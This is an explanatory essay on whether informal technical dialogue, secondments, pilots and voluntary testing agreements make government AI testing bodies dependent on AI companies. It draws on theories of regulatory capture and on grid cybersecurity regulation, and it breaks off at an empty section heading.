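# Does informal technical dialogue with industry make regulators dependent on AI firms?

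## What informal dialogue and dependence mean

Informal technical dialogue is the exchange of technical information between a public body and a company outside any procedure that the law requires or the public can join. It is one of the main ways governments learn what advanced AI models can do. Officials talk to engineers before drafting a rule, people move between companies and government, departments try out new models in pilot projects, and government testers examine unreleased models under agreements that the company can leave. The worry is that a government that learns about a risk mostly from the company creating it may lose, or never develop, the ability to judge that risk for itself.

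Governments rely on these channels because most of what they need to assess an AI model is inside the company that built it. To judge whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network, an assessor needs the model itself, preferably before release, records of how the company trained and tested it, and people who know how to get the best performance out of it. When Britain set up its testing body, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies, and that neither governments nor any other outsider could verify the results.

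The spending gap is also very large. In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, put worldwide AI spending at more than £2tn a year, against £80m for the British testing body, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Much of that £2tn buys chips and buildings rather than safety tests, so the ratio overstates the gap in spending on testing.

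### Four channels

Consultation before a rule is proposed is the oldest of these channels. A department with a rule in mind asks companies how the technology works, what is feasible and what it would cost. In October 2026 the British government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, and would work out the detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such talks are informal when no law decides who takes part and nobody has to publish what the participants said. In public comment, by contrast, the government publishes a draft, anyone may respond, and the responses normally go on the record. A week after the announcement, ministers tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with more detailed rules and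 "consultation with industry" to follow, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That phrase could mean informal talks or public comment.

Secondments and hiring transfer knowledge through people. In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while keeping a job, or a right to return, at another. Conflict-of-interest rules may limit what seconded or hired staff work on, but nobody records the technical judgement they bring with them. An inspection relies instead on a legal right to see particular records, regardless of where the inspector used to work.

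In a pilot programme, a public body tries a technology, or a new way of supervising it, on a small scale. The Cabinet Office described two pilots that used advanced models in cyber defence and helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Officials learn from a pilot how a model behaves in real use, which a laboratory test may not show. What they learn depends on what the pilot covers and what the supplier chooses to explain, whereas under a compulsory disclosure rule a company must hand over specified facts. A pilot can also make the public body a customer of the supplier.

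Voluntary testing agreements are the channel most specific to AI. Under a contract or memorandum, a company lets a government body examine its models, often before release. The US Commerce Department's testing centre signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Companies frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), published by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Although the agreements are signed and have detailed terms, they are informal in the sense that the company can stop. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts AI with car safety, where the federal road safety regulator crashes cars into walls itself, publishes the data and sets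 national standards.

### Capture and dependence

People who distrust these channels often call the danger "regulatory capture". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A good rule that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of the industry, as informal technical dialogue does at its best.

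A public body is dependent on a company if it needs that company's cooperation to reach, check or act on a conclusion the company disputes. Because this definition concerns what the body can do rather than what it decides, a dependent body may still make good decisions for years, as long as the companies are candid and their interests happen to match the public's.

A captured regulator may know its subject thoroughly. An agency could have its own laboratories and excellent scientists, for example, but its leaders might write weak rules because they hope for jobs in the industry. Wei and colleagues list this "revolving door" among the mechanisms of capture. More expertise would not solve that problem, though it might well end an agency's dependence on firms.

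Capture is also hard to diagnose in AI at present, because diagnosing it requires an outcome to judge and some agreement on what the public interest is. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, Wei and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals for regulation. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The sample was small, is now fairly old, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops such models, but agreeing on the public interest remains difficult. Dependence can be examined before anything has gone wrong, by asking what a public body would do if a company refused a request.

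Suppose a company reports that its new model gives a novice no useful help in making a biological weapon, and officials doubt it. They need access to the model to reach their own conclusion. To check that conclusion, they must be able to tell a real result from one produced by a poor test. To act on it, they must be able to warn ministers, publish or seek a delay without losing the means to do the same work next time. They may need the company's help in four ways.

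*Dependence for access to facts* means the body can get the model, the test records or the incident reports only if the company hands them over. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concern about reports that the British testing body had been unable to examine some models before release. Developers had agreed to that testing months earlier at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit.

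*Dependence for interpretation* is subtler. The body has the facts but needs the company to explain what they mean. The UK government's 2023 paper mentions an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. The developer's own engineers are often best placed to know which.

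*Dependence for people and money* arises when a body cannot staff or pay for its work without industry's help. The US centre gets $10 million a year, and by August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. This is a mild example, because OpenAI does not set the budget and its request may have been entirely public-spirited. But a testing body that needed such a company's backing to win funding would have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

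*Dependence for continued cooperation* means that the body could act now but would risk losing future access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The pressure came from another government, not from a company punishing the testers for an awkward finding, but the episode still shows that voluntary access can stop quickly and that the British side had no legal power to insist on it.

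A regulator can have one of these four kinds of dependence without the others. A well-paid team of first-rate scientists may have no model to test, and an agency with the right to demand any document may not understand what it receives. Reducing one kind of dependence can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, an agency that hires from industry because it struggles to interpret what it receives may come to rely on industry for staff.

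### Framing

These channels carry both facts and a framing of risks, meaning a choice of which harms count, how to measure them and what level is acceptable. A public body can have every fact right and still be answering a question that someone else chose. Wei and colleagues treat agenda-setting as a form of "information capture", in which industry shapes what policymakers know and attend to. Experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other channel.

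Governments, as well as industry, influence what the testing bodies examine. The British government chose four early areas for evaluation, set out in the 2023 paper on its testing body: misuse by criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The US government chose to concentrate its centre's work on national security, and NIST said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary.

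The choice of an acceptable level of harm is more exposed to company influence. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first was the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Where the law sets no threshold, testers are likely to use the ones companies have written for themselves.

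### Who oversees advanced AI

As of December 2026, three public bodies matter most here, but only the EU AI Office is a regulator, meaning a body that can make or enforce binding rules. The Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It has legal powers to demand information, evaluate models and seek fines. The other two are government testing institutes, which evaluate models but cannot order a company to do anything.

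The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has had this status from the start. Its founding paper stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. An earlier British government response to MPs promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing, though to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. These are roughly the things that a body dependent on firms cannot secure for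 itself.

British policy on this point is unsettled. In October ministers tabled a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Yet on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The contrary proposal, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, is a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm.

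The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST says its job includes serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians could now alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others expect the closer tie to the White House to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

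Neither testing institute writes rules or approves products, so the worry is that they pass a company's view of a risk on to the people who do. Under its founding paper, the UK institute was to share findings with policymakers and regulators, and NIST gives "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities as one purpose of the American agreements. If an institute's view of a model comes largely from the developer, a minister may take it for the government's own independent assessment.

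The need for cooperation may also affect whether a government creates a regulator. British officials fear that creating one could lose the UK institute its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Reynolds argued more broadly that a law might cut the whole country off from the most advanced models, and added that no country could pass such a law on its own. A reported fear is weak evidence of what decided the policy. But if it had any influence, the risk to the institute's access has already affected regulation, even though the institute has no regulatory power.

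## The case that dialogue makes regulators dependent

The reported fear among British officials, that creating a regulator could cost the UK institute its access to American models, is one step in a longer argument. On this view, informal technical dialogue makes public bodies dependent on AI companies even when everyone involved is honest. Pieced together from several authors, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

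1. Companies hold most of the expertise and evidence about advanced AI.
2. In informal channels, companies choose what to show.
3. Officials without expertise and evidence of their own cannot tell what is missing.
4. Officials who want to keep their access have a reason to avoid conclusions that companies would dislike.
5. So officials come to rely on the companies' framing of risks.

Few people dispute that AI companies hold most of the expertise. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that regulators have small budgets compared with the companies' research spending, struggle to hire technical staff and run into trade secrets. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and treats AI as a prime example.

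A company can give regulators selective evidence without intending to mislead them. Suppose it has run fifty tests on a new model and sends two engineers to brief officials for an hour. The engineers will discuss perhaps ten, probably the ones they understand best. The officials may check all ten carefully and find nothing wrong. Unless they know what a full set of tests looks like, or have run some themselves, they have no reason to ask about the other forty. An inspector with a legal right to the test records would at least know that the company had run fifty tests.

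The premise about access is that regulators who need a company's models have a motive to avoid displeasing it. If a testing institute publishes a damaging report, the company may deliver its next model late or not at all. Even without a threat, staff who think this possible may find it easier to call a borderline result inconclusive.

If all four premises hold, officials end up judging a model by tests and thresholds the company designed, and talking mostly about the harms the company studies. Two older accounts of regulation, one about information and one about social ties, explain how this could happen without bribery.

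### Information capture

One side can gain control of a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture" and traces it to a gap in American law. An agency writing a rule must consider every comment it receives, but the law does not limit how long or technical those comments may be. Courts limit the length and even the font size of legal briefs, so lawyers have to pick out what matters. Wagner uses the term "filter failure" for the lack of similar pressure on people who comment on rules.

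Companies with large technical and legal staffs send the agency everything they have. Taking part then becomes more work for everyone else, because somebody has to read it all. An environmental group may have trouble explaining to donors why it is paying an expert to study thousands of pages about valves, and may drop out halfway through. The agency is left with a record and threats of lawsuits that come mostly from industry. Its staff will not give way on every point, but Wagner thinks the pressure probably affects some of the choices in the final rule. This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist industry, and even when no company is trying to manipulate anyone.

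Wagner developed the idea from pollution and toxic-chemical rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and it only partly fits private talks about AI. Wagner studied "informal rulemaking", which, despite its name, is required by law and open to the public. Flooding the agency with information works because the agency has to consider all of it. Officials in a voluntary meeting with an AI company have no such duty and can ask for a two-page summary. Wagner accepts that people may filter what they say in a single meeting or phone call, although they have reasons to do the opposite over the whole life of a rule.

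In private dialogue about AI, officials are more likely to see too little information than too much. Wagner's account partly covers this, because Wagner counts secrecy as another way to make information harder for everyone else to use. An outside scientist cannot correct a company briefing she never sees, just as a small charity cannot correct ten thousand pages it has no time to read. In both cases, officials lose the critics who would have pointed out the weak spots.

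### Cultural capture

Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does because of the people they know and admire. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this "cultural capture" and applies the term to American bank regulators, who relaxed one rule after another before the crash of 2007–2009. Kwak thinks many of them sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public, and gives three reasons why they found such a contested idea so convincing.

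People trust those they regard as members of their own group. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Kwak describes an employee of a large bank's regular government regulator who told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you." The executive had introduced himself because he took the employee for one of the visiting staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency.

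People defer to those with high status, even on matters unrelated to the source of that status. In one experiment, researchers gave some players a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the players with stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the crash, bankers had wealth and glamour, and famous economists supported the bankers' mathematical models. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between those models and an older rule that everyone knew was crude.

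*Relationships.* People find it harder to act against those they meet regularly. The financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman was offered no material benefit except cookies at a friendly US Treasury briefing, but he left with more sympathy for the officials there and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak also cites the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who suggested that regulators like to cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work.

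Kwak expects these influences to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, as is the case in much of AI policy. But they can also work against industry. People who join an environmental agency often have strong views about protecting the environment, and their sense of identity makes them less sympathetic to industry. If an AI testing institute recruited mainly people who were worried about AI, its culture might make it too suspicious of companies.

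The experiments show that identity and status affect behaviour in small games, often among students. It is much harder to establish whether identity and status changed a particular banking rule. Kwak says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He conceded this to critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes.

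### What experts believe about AI

The 2024 study by Wei and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find out which kinds of influence are at work in AI policy. The interviewees came from universities, government and civil society, and Wei and colleagues counted how many of them identified each channel of influence:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention toward some problems and measures and away from others | 15 |
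| Advocacy | Make their case directly to policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Share, withhold or distort information selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from policymakers' deference to prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |

These figures record what experts believed in early 2024, not how far any channel changed a policy, and 15 mentions do not make agenda-setting twice as powerful as status. The interviews covered American AI policy in general, including the lobbying of legislators, so many of the answers have little to do with technical dialogue. Only about half the interviewees brought up information management, the channel closest to the premise that companies choose what to show. The interviewees may have overestimated influence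 they could see only from outside, or missed some that happened in private.

More recent work looks at records instead of asking for opinions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) classifies testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, statement by statement, to find the dominant ideas about the technology, especially those that reflect industry's view of the public interest. This can show which framings dominated the hearings, but not whether a senator would have thought differently without them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Hearings and comment periods are public and leave a record, but most private briefings do not, so their influence is harder to study.

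### Showing capture

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has tried with the historian David Moss to set a standard for such claims. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the collection in which Kwak's chapter appeared, reserve the word for regulation that an industry repeatedly turns to its own advantage, against the public interest and by its own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

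- set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Many famous examples of regulatory capture fall short of proving it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, by someone with an interest in the matter.

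Another standard example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which shielded existing stations from competitors. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that Moss and a co-author found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters, and that every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

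Critics could make the same mistake about AI if they infer improper influence whenever ministers choose the voluntary testing that companies prefer. The companies may have had the better argument. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, complains that a study of transport rules in Carpenter and Moss's own collection cannot distinguish improper business influence from businesses "winning arguments legitimately". Officials who need technical information from companies may also write rules that suit those companies while sincerely pursuing the public interest. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in the same collection that such rules can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

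The standard may be too strict, however. Wallach calls it exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss say it may lead them to miss real cases. Their closest example of proven capture in the United States is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, and even there they find part of the proof elusive. If hardly any case can meet the standard, failing to meet it is weak evidence that capture did not occur.

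In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose of the relevant statute as a benchmark for the public interest. This could work for the EU AI Office, but it helps little with the UK institute, which has no statutory powers.

Most of the argument about dependence meets these standards because it does not rely on anyone's intentions. It relies partly on where the engineers, models and test records are, which is a matter of fact. Companies can choose what to show in a voluntary briefing, although it would take evidence to establish that a particular company's choice was misleading. Officials might learn what was left out from a rival company, a former employee or their own tests. Without such sources, a public body is dependent whatever policy it adopts.

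The claim that officials avoid adverse conclusions to protect their access needs more support. A convincing case would include evidence that officials softened, delayed or dropped a finding because they feared losing access. The suggestion about a conflict-free working life is much more general, and the reported British fear was about creating a regulator rather than publishing a result.

The conclusion about framing also goes beyond the available evidence. If an institute and a company both test whether a model helps novices make weapons, the institute may have copied the company, or both may have seen that the question matters. The British government itself chose the UK institute's first four areas of work.

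Wagner's and Kwak's mechanisms can operate without any plan by industry. When they do, they do not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however much harm they cause.

### Stronger regulators or fewer rules

People who fear that companies will dominate their regulators draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Wei and colleagues want more technical expertise in government and civil society, legal requirements for access, and funding from outside industry. Von Knebel also wants regulators to build their own expertise, and warns that borrowing it from companies instead may deepen dependence over time.

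The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that large AI developers can shape the details of regulation because lawmakers have to rely on industry expertise. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the sellers of illegal alcohol and the preachers who both gained from bans on legal sales. In AI, the Baptists are safety advocates who make sincere moral arguments for regulation, and the bootleggers are large developers who quietly welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. R Street concludes that governments should write fewer rules and leave more to private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, which would compete to offer trustworthy assurances about AI models.

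*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central government regulator. It adds that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, health care and other established groups, so these groups, as well as AI developers, would have a reason to pressure the regulator.

Whether capture justifies removing a rule depends on how much good the rule still does. Moss and Carpenter call capture "weak" if the rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus the losses from capture, and "strong" if they fall short. A weakly captured rule is still better than no rule. Suppose a testing rule prevents £100m of harm and costs £40m. Industry influence that wasted £30m of the benefit would be a good reason to reform the rule, but the public would be better off without the rule only if the influence wasted more than £60m. Moss and Carpenter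 found little credible evidence of strong capture in the American agencies they reviewed. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, where many of the rules do not yet exist.

The calculation also leaves out dependence, which fewer rules would not remove. A government with no AI law must still decide whether to use a model in its hospitals and whether to warn the public about a new danger, and it must learn the facts from someone. A private certifier would need the developer's cooperation too, and Wei and colleagues list industry influence over private auditors and standard-setters as a separate form of capture.

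R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private oversight that works. Von Knebel cites the same agencies as a case of capture, because they lobbied for an official status that kept competitors out and contributed to the 2008 crisis. R Street could fairly reply that government granted that status, but the example still does not show that private overseers would be more independent of AI companies than public ones.

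## The case that dialogue makes regulators competent

Defenders of informal dialogue think that keeping industry at a distance makes a regulator more dependent, because it leaves the regulator ignorant. An agency that avoids informal contact has to learn about companies mainly from formal filings, which tend to cover only what the agency knew to ask about. In conversation, an engineer may mention that one test gave a strange result, or that nobody in the company trusts a certain measure, and the official then knows what to ask for in the next filing.

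An ignorant regulator can also write harmful rules. An essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* describes the computers that control power stations and similar equipment. For most of the twentieth century, these computers ran behind locked doors, and the lack of passwords could make them safer because operators could always get in during an emergency. Software updates that are routine in an office can make operators lose control of hazardous machinery. A regulator who knew only office computers might demand passwords and instant updates everywhere, making plants more dangerous. Reiss (2012) argues more generally that industry can help regulators limit unintended harm. Engineers could explain most of this at a public hearing, though, so it is a better argument for listening to industry than for doing so in private.

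### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) offer a fuller theory of why cooperation helps regulators learn. They advise regulators to try persuasion first, punish companies that cheat and forgive those that reform. Part of their evidence is Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes, where friendly inspectors received tips and those who behaved like tough law enforcers learned little. A mine's safety director might take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point out the files that proved it, so that the inspector could insist on the repair.

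Friendliness worked because people inside the company disagreed. An AI company's safety researchers might want similar help against their own managers. But the threat of punishment also mattered. Ayres and Braithwaite think people inform on others partly because they hope for leniency themselves, and they don't need leniency from an agency that never punishes.

They also recommend persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can, as in AI. Prosecution is slow and expensive, so a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

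Their model of cooperation comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who treats regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game both players gain if they cooperate, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Here is a version with invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Company meets the aim of the rules | Company 8, agency 8 | Company 0, agency 10 |
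| Company evades the rules | Company 10, agency 0 | Company 4, agency 4 |

If they meet only once, both cheat and score 4. If they expect to keep meeting, each can cooperate until the other cheats. A company that evades the rules then gains 2 points at once but loses 4 in every later round in which both cheat. With these scores, cooperation can last if the players value each round more than a third as much as the one before it.

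Repeated contact may also lead officials to care about the company's interests. Ayres and Braithwaite call this capture, but in their model a little of it helps. Suppose the agency gives the company's score 20% of the weight in its decisions and its own score 80%. Punishing a cooperative company over technicalities is then worth 8 to the agency (80% of 10), no more than being flexible. At 40%, tolerating a cheat is worth 4 (40% of 10), the same as punishing one. Between 20% and 40%, the agency is flexible with cooperative companies and still punishes cheats.

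Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". It would not count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use, because the public benefits. But nobody can measure such a percentage in a real agency, so officials could pass the upper limit without noticing.

An agency needs a range of penalties to make the threat of punishment believable. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a pyramid with persuasion at the bottom, then warning letters, fines, prosecution, temporary closure and finally the loss of a licence. An agency that can only close a company down will rarely dare to do it, and the company knows this. They expect that when an agency has the full range, most cases will be resolved by persuasion.

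The evidence for this is suggestive. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian agencies and found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. They could not measure how well those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists later research that supports the approach, including a review of what deters corporate crime and studies of tax and company disclosure. Much of this research concerns whether companies obey the rules rather than how much officials learn.

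### Equal access for public-interest groups

The Australian study also found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and hired many of them from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that the same conditions encourage harmful capture and corruption. Government testing of advanced AI meets at least some of these conditions, since it involves a handful of developers and repeated contact as new models appear. Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, but that also breaks up the relationships through which inspectors learn about companies.

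Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "tripartism", which gives a public-interest group all the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations with the company and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative goes round with the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can take the company to court if the inspector wrongly fails to act.

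This makes harmful capture more expensive, because the company has to win over the groups as well as the agency. If breaking a rule would earn a company £5m and winning over each body costs £2m, capturing the agency alone would be profitable, but capturing the agency and two groups would cost £6m, more than the company would gain. Groups that stay outside can also have an effect if they might join later. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to join only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still join.

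Braithwaite still considers a third party essential. Without one, he writes, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". His theory, one of the main ones in favour of cooperation, is therefore also an argument against leaving AI companies and officials to talk alone.

Tripartism has its own weaknesses. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for it "purely theoretical", and they designed it for enforcing settled laws, whereas many AI rules do not yet exist. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the involvement, which Scholz measured by counting complaints. They accept that a group without money or technical knowledge cannot do the job, and want the state to pay for expert help. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues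 that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

### Cybersecurity on the American power grid

The theory of regulatory capture treats knowledge mostly as something that companies have and inspectors need. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, argue that people create expertise through politics and working relationships, and that it is never neutral. They study the history of the standards that protect the US power grid from cyberattack, and the debate over them. Grid cybersecurity needed people who understood both office computers and the machinery of power stations. According to the essay on cybersecurity expertise, engineers and regulators have spent about 25 years trying to develop shared practices for such systems, and the field is still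 immature.

The arrangement is more formal than most dialogue about AI. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and a government regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves them and can order changes. The case therefore suggests that a regulator can become competent while working closely with industry, but not that voluntary talks alone would be enough.

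FERC now checks companies' work itself and has audited compliance with the cybersecurity standards every year since fiscal year 2016 (FERC, 2025). In the 2025 audits, most companies' procedures met the requirements, but staff found possible violations and remaining security risks, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

FERC has also demanded more than NERC, the industry body, proposed. In 2018 it widened the duty to report cyberattacks beyond NERC's existing requirements (Fields, *Improving National Security One Report at a Time*, 2021). In June 2025 it approved a NERC standard for monitoring network traffic inside the electronic perimeter around critical systems, but found that the standard fell short of its earlier instructions. Attackers could break into access-control systems outside the perimeter and then enter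 it disguised as trusted traffic. FERC gave NERC 12 months to extend the standard to those systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2025). FERC issued a second order in August, according to MRO (2026), one of the grid's regional bodies.

This is good evidence that a regulator can work closely with an industry and still reject its technical judgement. It is weaker evidence that the close work enabled FERC to do so, because FERC could also have learned from its own audits or from outside experts. FERC also had the legal power to insist on changes, but even so it sent the standard back to the industry body for rewriting.

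Roll Call's *Power Grid Needs Better Protection from Cyber Attack* (2014) reported that a group of energy security experts had found power companies reluctant to share information with one another, partly because they feared being accused of breaking the cybersecurity rules. The threat of penalties that makes cooperation work in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory can also discourage companies from sharing information.

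The other warning is that what a regulator learns from established firms may be inadequate when the industry changes. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that letting the electricity industry regulate itself through NERC made sense when regulated monopolies ran almost the whole system, but that climate change now calls for knowledge NERC lacks. An AI regulator that learned mainly from today's largest developers could also lack the knowledge it needs if a different kind of company or technology became important.

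### The testing institutes' own case

In the UK institute's founding paper, the government argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. The institute would provide evidence and early warnings but would not certify any model as safe. The government also complained that developers lacked clear channels for telling government what they knew. Because competition law and trade secrets limited what developers could tell one another, the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

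A tester that works with several rival companies can compare their models and methods, which no single company can easily do. The paper also pointed out that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive information. In these areas, companies may have more to learn than officials, which weakens the claim that companies hold nearly all the relevant expertise.

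The institutes also argue that joint work gets faults fixed. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work by the UK institute and the US centre with Anthropic and OpenAI. The work aimed to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The companies gave the UK institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which they might have withheld from testers who only wanted to expose their faults. Fixing a weakness protects the public straight away, whether or not a law follows. But agreeing on a repair doesn't show what would happen if the institute and the companies disagreed.

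Because AI keeps changing, a government can also always argue that it needs to understand more before it regulates. British ministers have rejected compulsory testing, though more for fear of losing access to models than for lack of knowledge.

### Understanding a company and contradicting it

An official can understand a company's reasoning and still be unable to challenge it. After a few meetings with the engineers, she may be able to explain their safety test and its pass mark to a minister, but she may not think of a better test if everything she knows about such tests came from the company. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's argument adds to this worry, because officials who build expertise with a company may also absorb its view of how much risk is acceptable.

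Defenders of dialogue can answer that an official who had never met the engineers would also lack a better test, and might not realise that she needed one. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed combining friendly talks with penalties and the involvement of outsiders. Reiss says it is an empirical question when close relations between industry and regulators serve the public, and the power grid shows that a regulator with such relations can still demand more.

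This is a good answer for a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU AI Office, but less convincing for the testing institutes, which have none. Braithwaite has adapted the theory for poor countries whose governments struggle to control powerful corporations. In his version, a weak regulator puts more pressure on a company by bringing in other organisations. The UK institute could likewise take a dispute to ministers, foreign partners or the public. But the company could then refuse to share its next model, because the institute has no legal right of access like the one that lets a mine inspector return after a dispute.

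## The case that powers and capacity decide the outcome

A third view is that what officials can do with the information matters more than how often they talk to companies. If a public body can check what companies tell it and act on what it finds, dialogue poses little risk and is often useful. A body that can do neither will come to depend on the companies, however carefully it runs the meetings.

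Regulators need capacity, meaning staff, money and their own tests, to check what companies tell them. To act, they also need powers, meaning legal rights to obtain evidence and order changes. People who hold this view don't want regulators to keep industry at a distance. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) points out that companies pay to produce information partly because they benefit from using it to influence regulation. An agency that shuts out that influence therefore also loses some of the information.

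### Complexity and capacity

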